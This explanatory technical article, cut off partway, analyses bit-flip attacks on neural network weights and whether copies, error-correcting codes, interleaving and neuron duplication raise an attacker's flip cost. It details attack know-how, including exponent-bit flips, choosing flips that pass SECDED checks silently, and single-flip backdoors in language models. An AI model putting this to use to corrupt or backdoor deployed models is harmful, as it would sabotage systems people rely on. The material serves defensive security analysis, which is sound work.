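# Single-point-of-failure attacks on neural network weights by an attacker who sees the whole system, and whether redundancy raises their cost

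## How weights are stored, and what an attacker with full knowledge can and cannot do

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a large set of numbers fixed by training. While the program runs, the weights are stored in memory as strings of 0s and 1s, called bits. A bit flip changes a stored 0 to a 1, or a 1 to a 0. A bit-flip attacker tries to ruin or redirect a network by flipping a few well-chosen bits, without changing the code or the inputs. In some networks flipping one particular bit is enough, and that bit is a single point of failure.

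Engineers usually address this sort of weakness with redundancy, such as spare copies, check bits that allow repair, or a design in which no one weight matters much. Redundancy helps against an attacker who can read every weight and knows every defence only if it raises the number of bits the attacker must change. That number depends heavily on how the computer stores a weight.

### One weight in two formats

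Each layer of a neural network multiplies its input signals (such as pixel values or numbers that encode words) by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, usually after a simple non-linear step. If the weight that multiplies signal x changes by Δw, the sum it contributes to shifts by x·Δw. Later layers can shrink or amplify this error.

The standard 32-bit floating-point format is scientific notation in binary. It spends one bit on the sign s, eight on an exponent e and 23 on a fraction m, and the value is

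(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m/2^23).

*Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, 2020) uses the example of a weight of 0.3504, which is about 1.40 × 2^−2. The stored exponent is therefore 125, or 01111101 in binary. Flipping the leading 0 changes the exponent to 253, which multiplies the weight by 2^128 and makes it 1.40 × 2^126, or about 1.2 × 10^38. The largest number the format can hold is about 3.4 × 10^38, so multiplying this weight by a signal of 3 would exceed the limit, and the computer would record infinity.

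The effect of a flip depends on its direction. Any weight with magnitude below 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so flipping that bit to 1 makes the weight enormous. In a weight of magnitude 2 or more, the bit flips from 1 to 0 and the weight shrinks to almost nothing. This is consistent with Hong's results from 19 image classifiers, where the harmful flips were mostly in the exponent and mostly went from 0 to 1.

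To save memory, engineers often quantize a model: they store each weight as a small integer q, commonly of 8 bits, and keep one scale for a whole group of weights. The machine then computes with the scale times q. The integer is in two's complement, which Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, write out as a sum. For 8 bits it reads

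q = −128·b7 + 64·b6 + 32·b5 + … + 1·b0,

so the top bit alone carries a negative value. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.5. The usual rule sets the scale to 0.5/127, about 0.0039, and 0.3504 becomes the integer 89, or 01011001. A flip of the top bit gives 11011001, which is 89 − 128 = −39, and the weight lands at −0.154. It has moved 128 steps in a range of 256. As Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, put it in general form, a flip in bit j moves the integer by 2^j, and a flip of the sign bit moves the weight by half its range.

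| Format | Bit flipped | 0.3504 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | top exponent bit | about 1.2 × 10^38 |
| 32-bit float | sign bit | −0.3504 |
| 32-bit float | lowest exponent bit | 0.1752 |
| 32-bit float | lowest fraction bit | 0.3504, changed by about 3 × 10^−8 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.0039 | top bit | −0.154 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.0039 | second bit | 0.098 |
| 8-bit integer, scale 0.0039 | lowest bit | 0.346 |

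Flipping a bit in the 8-bit weight in this example cannot take it outside the range from about −0.504 to 0.5. This limit gives quantization its reputation for withstanding bit flips, which is largely deserved when the flips are random. Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, flipped random single bits in the quantized weights of ResNet18, a small image classifier, and the median loss of accuracy was zero. A chosen flip can still do a good deal of harm if it moves a weight by half its range and that weight multiplies a strong signal. An attacker can also flip a bit in the scale, which is usually a floating-point number, and so shift every weight in its group.

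### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can change

Knowing the model, knowing the defence and being able to write to memory are separate capabilities, but discussions of these attacks often conflate them.

*Terminal Brain Damage* (Hong, Frigo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what an attacker knows about a model from which bits the attacker can flip. Its "surgical" attacker can flip an intended bit, while its "blind" attacker cannot control where a flip lands. Full knowledge of the model gave the blind attacker no significant advantage, because that attacker could not act on it. Conversely, an attacker who can place flips precisely can succeed with little knowledge. Abumandour and colleagues built an attack that needs the network's architecture but no weight values, gradients (how the error changes with each weight) or test data. With flips placed ideally, it reduced ten models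 to random guessing in 81.5 to 100% of runs. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) assumes an attacker who can read and overwrite the weights but has no data and cannot run the model even once.

An attacker can easily obtain the weights of an open model. *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) assumes an attacker who identifies within a few interactions which public model a service runs, downloads the same weights, and searches for critical bits on their own machine. Only the bit flips have to happen on the victim's machine. But the attacker can't learn from the download how the operator has protected the deployed copy.

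The usual labels for levels of knowledge are white-box, grey-box and black-box. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one with full knowledge of the system, and its definition takes in knowledge of any mitigations. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, and grey-box covers everything between. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, adapt the scheme to bit flips, and their version is the one used from here on:

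- A black-box attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights, so flips are unguided.
- A grey-box attacker knows the stored weights and can compute gradients, but does not know the defence's internal settings or secret key.
- A white-box attacker knows all of that and the defence as well, settings included.

Papers use the term "grey-box" differently. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies it to an attacker who knows only the architecture. Wang and colleagues apply it to an attacker who knows which language model is part of a larger image-and-text system, but not the model's weight values in that system. Both attackers know much less than Liu and Chen's attacker.

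Full knowledge is hardest to define when a defence uses a secret key, for example to decide which weights share a block of check bits. Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography, is that a system should stay secure when the opponent knows everything about it except the key. This could be read as allowing a test to be called white-box while the key stays hidden. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) uses the term that way, on the condition that the key is replaceable and nobody can extract it. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) calls much the same situation grey-box. The rule in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) is stricter than the 2020 paper's usage: a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the underlying system,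 and a defender who keeps some value secret should justify why that is reasonable.

It seems right to assume that an attacker with full visibility can also see any key used to load the weights, unless a study explains why not, for example because the key depends on a seed fixed in hardware that software cannot read. The machine has to keep the key somewhere to use it each time it loads the weights, and whoever can read the weights may be able to read the key too.

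Whether a defence works can depend on whether the attacker knows its key. SANAI, a scheme by Rahaman and colleagues, hides check bits inside the weights and uses a key to scatter neighbouring weights across different blocks. On a small language model, an attacker without the key introduced up to 1,300 errors, and the code repaired them all. When the attacker had the key, 650 errors defeated the repair and raised perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from about 18 to 1,170.

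### Counting the cost

Three quantities make results comparable. The writable domain is the set of stored bits that an experiment lets the attacker change. The flip cost C(D) is the smallest number of bits in that domain whose change causes a stated amount of damage D. The cost multiplier is the ratio

M(D) = C(D) with the defence ÷ C(D) without it.

In one test, Rahaman and colleagues found that 26 flips wrecked an undefended model. An attacker who knew the layout of the code, with no key in use, needed roughly 600 errors to do equal damage, about 23 times as many.

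Liu and Chen count flipped bits by comparing the clean and corrupted weights, so a bit that flips twice counts as unchanged. They also keep the writable domain fixed while varying the attacker's knowledge. It contains the 8-bit weights of a language model's linear layers, but not the scales, the table that turns words into numbers, the parameters that normalize signals between layers, or the defence's own stored data. Their white-box attacker knows all of these but cannot change them. This is reasonable for studying one kind of fault, but the resulting multiplier gives no information about an attacker who can change the scales. Any defence that stores extra data also creates extra bits to attack, and a study that puts those bits out of reach can make the defence look better than it is. Rahaman and colleagues make a similar assumption in their main tests on random errors, where the layers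 that carry the check bits stay free of errors.

A ratio of two flip counts is meaningful only if both counts also use the same damage threshold. Hong and colleagues count a weight as vulnerable if one flip lowers the model's accuracy by more than a tenth, whereas Liu and Chen count a failure when perplexity passes 100. An experiment finds a set of flips that works, not necessarily the smallest one, so its count is an upper bound on the number of flips needed.

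### Collapse, targeted error, backdoor

Most of this research concerns general collapse, where the attacker wants the model to become useless on every input. Almalky and colleagues write that goal as changing the weights to maximize the average error over all inputs. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong result. In some studies that means one chosen answer to every input, and in others it means wrong answers to a few inputs and normal behaviour elsewhere. *TFL* (2026) describes an attack of the second kind, which plants false answers to chosen prompts in a language model, typically with fewer than 50 bit flips. A backdoor is a still more specific attack, in which the model goes wrong only when an input contains a trigger pattern that the attacker has picked.

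These goals take different numbers of flips, so a flip count is hard to interpret without a stated goal. A defence may also make one goal much harder to reach and hardly affect another. Rahaman and colleagues rebuilt two published attacks against the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The first used ten flips to lower the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing earns about 25%, from 71% to 27%, and the model's text became gibberish. The second, which had to keep the text fluent while spoiling the answers, used 160 flips and lowered the score from 70% to 37%, while perplexity rose only from 10.9 to 12.3. Some hidden attacks need far fewer flips. Liu and Chen cite one called ONEFLIP that plants a backdoor with a single flip.

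### Why a limited supply of flips matters

Bits can flip by accident when a device runs at reduced voltage, when its memory ages, or when radiation strikes a cell. Attackers can also flip them deliberately. The best-studied method is Rowhammer, which exploits a weakness of ordinary computer memory (DRAM). DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Repeatedly accessing one row makes charge leak faster from the rows beside it, and some of their cells change value before the memory next refreshes them. The attacker needs no permission to write to the victim's data, but can flip only certain sparse cells, each in a direction determined by the physical chip. An attacker who controls the operating system, the firmware, or a device with direct access to memory is much less constrained and can overwrite the weights.

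Making an attacker change more bits does little to stop privileged software of that kind. If the software can change a million bits about as easily as one, raising the number required from one to a thousand gives almost no protection unless another mechanism detects the change. The same increase may be enough to stop a Rowhammer attack because, as Galil and colleagues point out, Rowhammer's flips are too sporadic for massive coordinated changes. Liu and Chen's defence raised the number of bits needed to reproduce three particular one-bit failures to between 1,906 and 12,197. An attacker limited to a handful of flips could not reproduce the failures that way, though other methods may do the same damage with fewer flips.

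An attack can quickly become harder as the number of specific bits it must flip grows. Suppose one bit in a thousand sits on a memory cell that can flip the required way, the weak cells are independent of each other, and the attacker cannot influence where the weights land in memory. The probability that the attacker can flip one specific bit is then one in a thousand. For two specific bits it is one in a million, and for k it is 1/1000^k. Real attackers can do better, since they can try to steer the victim's data onto cells they already know to be weak.

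Attackers can also use methods that work with many different bits. A scarcity of flippable bits protects a model well against attacks that need particular bits, but much less against these. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory with only 0.01 flippable bits per million. Three earlier attacks that depend on flipping exact bits never reduced any of six models to random guessing. The team's own attack, which can use a flip anywhere in a few small, high-precision parts of the model, succeeded in up to 84% of runs.

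## What copies and codes guarantee in theory

The simplest way to make an attacker flip more bits is to store several copies of every bit and use the majority value. Error-correcting codes do the same with much less storage, and designers can also duplicate neurons within the network. For each method, fairly simple mathematics gives the number of flips an attacker with full knowledge needs, which is usually far smaller than the method's performance against accidental errors would suggest.

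### Majority voting

Suppose an operator keeps n copies of a weight file, with n odd, and the computer reads each bit from every copy and uses the majority value. To change one bit, the attacker must flip it in at least (n + 1)/2 copies. An attack on a single point of failure, which takes one flip on an unprotected model, therefore takes two flips against three copies and three against five. Forcing the attacker to make 100 flips would require 199 copies. Keeping n copies multiplies the required flips by (n + 1)/2 and the storage by n. The same multipliers apply when an attack needs many bits, because the computer takes the majority for each bit separately. For example, an attack that takes 50 flips on an unprotected model takes 100 against three copies.

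Voting protects much better against accidental errors than against deliberate ones. If each stored bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, a vote among three copies gives the wrong value only when at least two are wrong, which has probability 3p² − 2p³. If p is one in a million, that is about three in a trillion. Triplication therefore makes an accidental error more than 300,000 times rarer, but it only doubles the number of bits an attacker must flip to cause an error deliberately.

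Two copies can reveal an error but can't be used to repair it. A single flip makes the copies disagree but doesn't show which is right, according to lecture notes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison. If an attacker flips the same bit in both copies, they agree on the wrong value. An operator who only needs to detect errors can also use three copies, stopping whenever any two disagree. The attacker must then flip the same bit in all three to stay unnoticed.

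All of this assumes that the copies are separate when the attack happens. If the operator makes three copies of a file that the attacker has already altered, the copies agree and the vote returns the altered values. The vote also cannot correct a bit flipped afterward, while the computer holds the winning value for the multiplication.

### When the voter itself can fail

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, asked how reliable a machine can be when every part of it sometimes fails, including the parts that count votes. The lectures appeared in print in 1956. In his model each part gives the wrong output with probability ε each time it operates, regardless of what the rest of the machine is doing. Three copies of a circuit, each wrong with probability η, feed a majority part that has its own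 error rate ε. The voted output is then wrong with probability

η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

If the circuits are wrong 5% of the time and the voter 0.5% of the time, the result is wrong about 1.2% of the time. Better circuits would lower that rate a little, but not below the voter's 0.5%, because a machine can't be more reliable than the single part that produces its final answer.

For stored weights, the final part is whatever memory holds the voted value until the computer uses it. If the attacker can write to that memory, one flip is still enough to corrupt a single point of failure, however many copies are stored. The claim that three copies double the number of flips needed therefore holds only if the attacker cannot write to that memory after the vote.

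Von Neumann proved that repeated voting inside a machine can keep errors under control in a circuit of any depth if parts fail less than about 0.73% of the time. But his construction roughly triples the number of parts for every step of the computation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he put slightly above the number of electrons in the universe.

His better solution was to avoid having a final part by carrying each signal on a bundle of N lines, so that no single line decides the outcome. A bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are on. Anything in between is a malfunction. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, one operation malfunctions about 2.7% of the time on bundles of 1,000 lines, and less than once in a billion operations on bundles of 10,000. He estimated that a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would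 need about 14,000 lines per signal to run eight hours between errors.

An attacker who chooses which lines to corrupt needs just over 7% of them, or about 980 out of 14,000, to push a clean bundle into the malfunction zone. That is a large number, but simple voting among 14,000 copies would give more protection for the same redundancy, because the attacker would have to flip about 7,000 of them.

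The scheme also depends on errors being randomly spread. Between operations, a restoring stage splits each line into three, shuffles all the lines and takes a majority vote in each group of three. If 7% of the lines are wrong and randomly scattered, only about 1.4% are wrong afterwards. An attacker who knows the shuffle can corrupt lines that feed the same votes. Each wrong line feeds three votes and two wrong inputs are enough to make a vote wrong, so in the worst arrangement the share of wrong lines rises from 7% to 10.5%. Von Neumann's analysis excludes such an attacker because it assumes that errors are independent and that the shuffle keeps them randomly spread. He considered a fixed, independent failure rate unrealistic even for ordinary faults.

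### Minimum distance and the correction limit

Voting wastes storage because each extra copy of a bit protects only that bit. An error-correcting code computes each check bit from many data bits, so it helps protect all of them. The data bits and their check bits form a codeword, and only some strings of bits are valid codewords. The minimum distance d of the code is the smallest number of positions in which any two different codewords differ.

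When the stored string is not valid, a decoder replaces it with the nearest valid codeword, if one is near enough. This is certain to restore the original as long as the number of errors is no more than the correction limit

t = (d − 1)/2, rounded down.

The simplest example is storing three copies of a bit. The only valid codewords are 000 and 111, which differ in all three positions, so the minimum distance d is 3 and the number of errors the code can always correct, t, is 1.

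Going one error past the limit can do much more damage than leaving one error unrepaired. Suppose d = 2t + 1, the memory holds codeword A, and another valid codeword B differs from A in exactly d positions. The attacker flips the bits in t + 1 of those positions. The stored string is now t + 1 flips away from A but only t away from B, so a decoder working as designed flips the remaining t bits and delivers B. The model receives a word with 2t + 1 wrong bits, although the attacker flipped only t + 1.

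If the attacker flips all d positions, the memory holds B itself. B is a valid codeword, so none of the code's own checks can detect the change. A separate check, such as a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the whole file), could still catch it. A white-box attacker can find suitable positions without much difficulty. In a linear code, the kind that memory chips generally use, the patterns of flips that turn one valid codeword into another are the same whatever data the memory holds, so the attacker can compute them once from the code's published design.

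Most sets of t + 1 errors are less useful to the attacker. They often leave a string that is not within t errors of any valid codeword, so the decoder reports an error it cannot repair. When d is even, t + 1 errors always have this result, because the string is at least as far from every wrong codeword as from the right one. So t + 1 errors are enough to defeat the repair, but doing so without detection may require a particular choice of positions or one more flip.

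The table compares two codes with plain copying. The code in the last row is one that Rahaman and colleagues use in SANAI.

| Protection | Extra storage | Errors surely repaired (t) | Fewest errors that can defeat repair | Fewest errors that can pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 copies | 200% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 9 copies | 800% | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| SECDED, 64 data bits + 8 check bits | 12.5% | 1 | 2 | 4 |
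| SANAI's lighter code, 96 data bits + 32 check bits | 33% | 4 | 5 | at least 9 |

Codes clearly protect against a single point of failure with less storage than copies do. The lighter SANAI code adds a third to the storage and forces an attacker to make five flips, while voting would need nine copies to force as many.

The comparison changes when an attack must flip several bits, because all the bits in a codeword share its correction limit of *t* errors. Suppose that *a* of the bits the attack must flip are in one codeword, and that the decoder leaves a codeword unchanged if it has more than *t* errors. If *a* is at least *t* + 1, those flips are enough to exceed the limit. If *a* is smaller, the attacker must add harmless flips to bring the total to *t* + 1. Each codeword the attack touches therefore requires *a* or *t* + 1 flips, whichever is larger, and the whole attack requires the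 sum of these numbers.

If a code corrects up to t = 4 flipped bits per codeword and ten damaging bits sit in ten different codewords, the attacker needs 50 flips, five times as many as without the code. If the same ten bits sit in two codewords, five in each, the attacker needs only ten flips, the same number as without the code. The second case is plausible because damaging weights tend to sit close together in a few sensitive layers, and engineers often build codewords from neighbouring weights.

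### Chance and choice in a 72-bit memory word

SECDED is the standard code for memory that corrects its own errors. It adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, and its minimum distance of 4 allows it to repair one error and detect two. Thunig, Borchert and colleagues, in *Hybrid Hardware/Software Detection of Multi-Bit Upsets in Memory*, simulated every possible combination of three to eight errors in a 72-bit word protected by a widely used version called a Hsiao code. Their results stand beside the chance of each number of errors when every bit is wrong independently with probability one in a million:

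| Errors in the word | Probability by chance | What the decoder does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 × 10^−5 | repairs it |
| 2 | 2.6 × 10^−9 | raises an alarm |
| 3 | 6.0 × 10^−14 | raises an alarm in 43.55% of cases, flips a fourth bit in 56.45% |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10^−18 | raises an alarm in 99.18% of cases, notices nothing in 0.82% |

These percentages follow from how the code works. Each of the 72 bits has a unique 8-bit signature containing an odd number of 1s. When the computer reads a word, the decoder computes the exclusive-or of the signatures of all the wrong bits. This combined signature has a 1 in each position where an odd number of those signatures have a 1.

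If one bit is wrong, the combined signature matches that bit's signature, so the decoder flips it back. With two wrong bits, the combined signature has an even number of 1s, matches no single bit and triggers an alarm. With three, the number of 1s is odd again. Of the 128 8-bit strings with an odd number of 1s, 72 are signatures of bits in the word, so in roughly 72/128 = 56% of cases the result matches a fourth, correct bit, which the decoder then flips. With four wrong bits, the number of 1s is even, and in about one case in 128 the result is all zeros, the same as for a word without errors. Thunig and colleagues found that this pattern holds for up to eight wrong bits, with the decoder miscorrecting about 56% of odd-sized errors and detecting more than 99% of even-sized ones without trying to repair them.

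The probabilities in the second column don't matter for an attacker who controls the bits. Two flips in a word produce an alarm, but three well-chosen flips produce a silent error. Choosing them is easy, because for a given target bit there are 2,485 ways to pick two other bits in the same word, and on average about 1,400 of these cause a miscorrection that leaves the target wrong. The decoder then reports a routine one-bit repair and passes on a word with four wrong bits.

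Alarms and miscorrections need separate flip counts because they serve different attack goals. If the computer stops when the alarm sounds, an attacker who only wants to take the service down needs two flips, while one who wants wrong answers needs three. SECDED therefore multiplies the number of flips needed to exploit a single point of failure by 2 or 3, depending on what counts as damage and what the machine does after an alarm.

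A miscorrection can push the multiplier below 1. Suppose an attack needs four particular bits flipped, and flipping all four turns one valid codeword into another. The attacker must make four flips on unprotected memory but only three with SECDED, because the decoder makes the fourth, so the multiplier is 0.75. Only about 8,400 of the 1,028,790 possible sets of four bits in a word have this property, so few attacks would benefit, but it means that neither t + 1 nor even 1 is a guaranteed minimum for the multiplier.

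The gap between random errors and errors an attacker chooses widens over a whole model. A billion 8-bit weights fill 125 million such words. At one error per million bits, an average of about 0.3 of those words would hold two errors at any moment, and the odds of a silent miscorrection anywhere in the model would be about one in 240,000. Blaum (1985) linked the lifetime of SECDED memory to a generalized form of the birthday problem, which is to find how many people must enter a room before two share a birthday. Here, about 14,000 random errors must strike, on average, before two hit the same word, whereas an attacker who chooses where errors land needs only two.

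Operators make accidental failures less likely by scrubbing, which means regularly reading through the memory and repairing each single error before a second one occurs alongside it. Scrubbing limits the time an attacker has to place the second flip but doesn't raise the number of flips needed.

Since most miscorrections look like routine repairs, Thunig and colleagues propose treating every repair the decoder reports as suspicious and having software recompute a checksum of the data. In simulations with random three-bit errors, this cut silent errors from miscorrection by 98.5% compared with SECDED alone, and the programs executed 29% more instructions. The gain against a white-box attacker would probably be smaller. Four flips that form a valid pattern trigger no report, so the software doesn't recompute the checksum. And if the checksum is a plain sum, the attacker can keep it unchanged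 by choosing flips that raise one number by as much as they lower another.

### Interleaving as balls thrown into bins

Attackers gain from damaging bits that share a codeword. One response is interleaving, which places neighbouring weights in different codewords. In the keyed version, a secret key determines a random assignment of weights to codewords. The attacker can still choose the bit flips that would hurt the model most, but those flips are distributed among the codewords at random, like balls thrown into bins.

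A codeword that can correct t flips fails if it receives t + 1 or more. If flips land at random among M codewords, the probability that t + 1 particular flips all land in the same one is 1/M^t. Multiplying this by the number of ways to choose t + 1 flips out of F gives an upper limit on the chance that any codeword fails. With 10,000 codewords, t = 4 and 500 flips, that chance is at most about one in 39,000. With 10,000 flips, the average is one per codeword, but random flips are spread unevenly, and about 37 codewords would receive five or more.

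Rahaman and colleagues state more generally that, with F flips and M codewords, the codeword with the most errors has on average on the order of F/M + log M / log log M errors. They conclude that with high probability no codeword exceeds the limit. But the second term grows very slowly with the number of codewords, so the formula alone does not guarantee that every codeword stays below a fixed limit such as 4. The conclusion is safe when the flips are few compared with the codewords, as in the example with 500.

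The theorem requires the attacker to choose the flips without knowing the assignment. An attacker who knows it can look up which weights share a codeword with their target and flip t + 1 bits there, the same number they would need without interleaving. Interleaving therefore doesn't protect a single point of failure any better against a white-box attacker who holds the key.

Interleaving can still help a little when an attack needs many bits, even if the attacker knows the full map. Scattering the ten damaging bits of the earlier example over ten codewords raises the number of flips needed from 10 back to 50, because each codeword now needs its own harmless extra flips. Known interleaving can therefore restore a multiplier that clustering had reduced, but can't raise it above t + 1. This agrees with the tests of SANAI, in which an attacker with the key did less damage with the same number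 of errors than when the code grouped neighbouring weights.

The argument assumes that the attacker chooses all the flips before learning anything about the assignment. It doesn't cover an attacker who lacks the key but can flip some bits, watch how the model behaves and try again. Such an attacker might learn which weights share a codeword.

One guarantee in the same work doesn't depend on a secret. SANAI's stronger code can repair 12 errors per codeword, and in one configuration each codeword covers only 12 weights. The decoder can therefore repair the damage even if an attacker flips every sign bit in the protected layers, as long as the attacker flips no other bits. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker flips all 12 sign bits in a codeword plus a 13th bit, which can be another bit in one of the weights or a check bit.

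### Copies inside the network

The methods so far protect the file without changing the network, but designers can also build redundancy into the network. Suppose a neuron computes one of a layer's sums and applies an activation function (the non-linear step) to give an output y, which a later unit multiplies by a weight w. If a designer replaces the neuron with k identical ones and divides each outgoing weight by k, the later unit receives k × (w/k) × y = w·y, so the network computes the same function as before. The later unit's sum combines the copies, so no voter or decoder is needed.

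If a fault changes the output of one copy by δ, the sum shifts by wδ/k instead of wδ. An attacker must corrupt all k copies to reproduce the original error, so the multiplier for that flip can be as high as k, compared with (k + 1)/2 for voting. But unlike voting, averaging shrinks an error without removing it. Suppose the model fails when the sum shifts by T, and one flip in the original network shifts it by A. With k copies, the attacker needs kT/A flips, rounded up. If A is ten times T, one flip is still enough against five copies, and 30 copies raise the number needed only to three.

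*Complete and Partial Fault Tolerance of Feedforward Neural Nets* (Phatak and Koren, 1995) shows that networks with replicated hidden neurons need at least threefold redundancy to tolerate every possible single fault, where a fault freezes a part at a fixed value. Suppose each copy of a neuron outputs +1 or −1, and only the sign of the copies' sum matters. If one of two copies freezes at the wrong value, the two cancel, but if one of three does, the sum shrinks to a third of its original size and keeps the right sign. The sum works as a majority vote, so its sign is right as long as fewer than half of the copies are wrong.

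They found that their networks usually needed much more than threefold redundancy for complete protection, and they judged ordinary triplication with voting the best way to achieve it in most cases. The first added copy improved partial protection the most.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, give a bound that also covers chosen faults. They start from a network that is more accurate than it has to be: its error is at most ε′, and the application can accept a larger error ε. For a single hidden layer whose neurons produce outputs between 0 and 1, the network stays within ε after losing any set of neurons no larger than

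(ε − ε′) / w_m,

where w_m is the largest outgoing weight. The proof is short. Each lost neuron removes at most w_m from the output, so the losses add up to at most their number times w_m. If the tolerated error is 0.1, the actual error 0.02 and the largest weight 0.04, the network can lose any two neurons. After tenfold duplication the largest weight is 0.004 and the network can lose any 20.

The word "any" matters because the worst case in their proof is an adversary who removes the neurons with the largest weights and finds the input on which those neurons affect the output most. The later paper *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2019) bounds the error when a small random subset of neurons or weights fails. This bound is useful for unreliable chips, but it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses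 the subset.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui extend their bound to neurons that send wrong values instead of sending nothing, to faulty connections, and to networks with many layers. They assume that no connection can carry a value larger than some limit C, and that the activation function never magnifies a change in its input by more than a factor K. A single layer can then tolerate about (ε − ε′)/(C·w_m) neurons that send wrong values. In a deeper network, the error can grow at each layer by a factor of up to K times the number of neurons times the largest weight.

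Duplicating every layer k times leaves that growth per layer roughly unchanged, since there are k times as many neurons and each weight is k times smaller. The last layer still divides the error by k, so the 1/k bound carries over to deep networks, but it is often too weak to be useful there. With 1,000 neurons per layer, a largest weight of 0.1 and K = 1, the possible error grows a hundredfold per layer, or by 10^18 over nine layers, and no realistic k can offset that. Errors in real networks presumably grow much less than in this worst case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

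Storage also grows faster than the number of neurons. When two adjacent layers both have k copies of each neuron, every copy in one connects to every copy in the other, and the weights between them take up k² times the space. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui add that a network with small weights needs more neurons to reach the same sums.

Their model treats every connection as a separate physical part, as in some brain-inspired chips, but most software doesn't work that way. An image classifier typically stores each weight once and reuses it at every position in the image, so one flipped bit causes faults in many connections at once. A bound on faulty connections therefore overstates the number of bit flips such a network can tolerate.

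### Why the bound depends on the number format

The guarantee requires a limit on the values a connection can carry. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that without one, no network can tolerate even one neuron that sends arbitrary values, because that neuron can always send a value large enough to outweigh all the others. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, described a milder version of this problem in analogue circuits, where a neuron stuck at the supply voltage can do much more harm than a dead one. Their remedy was to use many more neurons and cap the contribution of each.

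A bit flip changes a weight stored as an 8-bit integer by at most 128 steps of the scale. To divide all the outgoing weights of a duplicated layer by k, the designer can leave the integers unchanged and divide the scale by k. Each step is then k times smaller, and so is the damage from any flip in those integers, so the 1/k bound holds in this case.

In 32-bit floating point, the limit C is the largest number the format can hold, about 3.4 × 10^38. With this limit, the single-layer example, which can tolerate 20 losses, can tolerate only about 6 × 10^−38 faults, which means none. If the neuron with the weight of 0.3504 in the earlier example has a thousand copies, each outgoing weight is 0.0003504. Flipping the top exponent bit still multiplies that weight by 2^128, making it about 1.2 × 10^35. This is a thousand times smaller than the 1.2 × 10^38 that would result without the copies, but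 reducing the error to an ordinary size would take more than 10^38 copies.

In other cases duplication has no effect. A weight of exactly zero is still zero after division by k, and the same flip turns it into 2 regardless of the number of copies. If a corrupted copy outputs infinity, dividing by k still gives infinity. A majority vote on the stored bits would discard any of these errors, because the size of the minority's error does not affect the vote.

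Designers can restore the bound by limiting the signals. If every hidden neuron's activation function keeps its output between 0 and 1, a huge incoming weight can only push one copy to the edge of that range, and the other copies dilute the effect. The weights that feed the final output stay exposed because no such function follows them. Many current networks use activation functions with no upper limit and would need an explicit cap on their signals. Quantized models are still exposed through their floating-point scales, because the cap on each integer does not limit the damage from flipping an exponent bit in a scale.

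## Simulated attacks on unprotected weights: how few flips are enough

Copies and codes multiply the number of bit flips an attack needs, so their value depends on how many it needs against an unprotected model. Researchers estimate that number by loading a model on their own machine, changing chosen bits in its weights and measuring how much worse it performs. This simulation assumes that every chosen bit flips, which real memory does not guarantee.

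### Testing every bit of a small network

Until the late 2010s, most researchers expected a network's accuracy to fall gradually as more of its weights were damaged. Engineers routinely deleted many of a network's weights to make it faster, with little loss of accuracy. Random errors also did little harm in one study that Hong and colleagues cite, where corrupting 2,600 of an image classifier's 2.5 million weights lowered its accuracy by no more than 5%. But these experiments measured the typical effect of many arbitrary changes, and an attacker looks for the single change that does the most damage.

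Hong and colleagues searched for that worst case in 19 image classifiers that stored their weights as 32-bit floating-point numbers. Eight were small networks for reading handwritten digits, with roughly 22,000 to 86,000 weights each. The team flipped every bit of every weight in these eight, one at a time, and measured the accuracy after each flip. Doing the same for a network of 138 million weights would have taken about 942 days, so the team sampled the larger models. In the five largest, they flipped only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen weights and repeated the draw five times.

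In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the weights had at least one bit whose flip destroyed more than a tenth of the model's accuracy. In every model, flipping a single bit in one weight could destroy more than 90% of the accuracy. The shares for the larger models are probably slight underestimates, since the team skipped most of their bits.

The damage came mainly from the flip described earlier, a top exponent bit changing from 0 to 1. Close to half of the weights were vulnerable, even though nearly all have a 0 there, because most of these networks used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative sums with zero. A huge negative weight usually produces a huge negative sum, which ReLU discards. When the team trained one of the digit readers with a function that lets negative values through, the vulnerable share rose from 50% to 99%.

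Quantizing the weights of a digit classifier cut the share from about 50% to 1 or 2%, so for a while quantization looked like a promising defence.

### Progressive bit search

Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, showed that an attacker can ruin a quantized network by combining several flips. Their progressive bit search needs the weights, the gradients and a small batch of test images. The images don't need correct labels, because the search measures error against the undamaged network's answers.

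The search begins by working out which bits matter. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to one weight, meaning the rate at which the error rises as the weight increases. Bit j of an 8-bit integer is worth 2^j steps of the scale, so the gradient with respect to that bit is

g × scale × 2^j,

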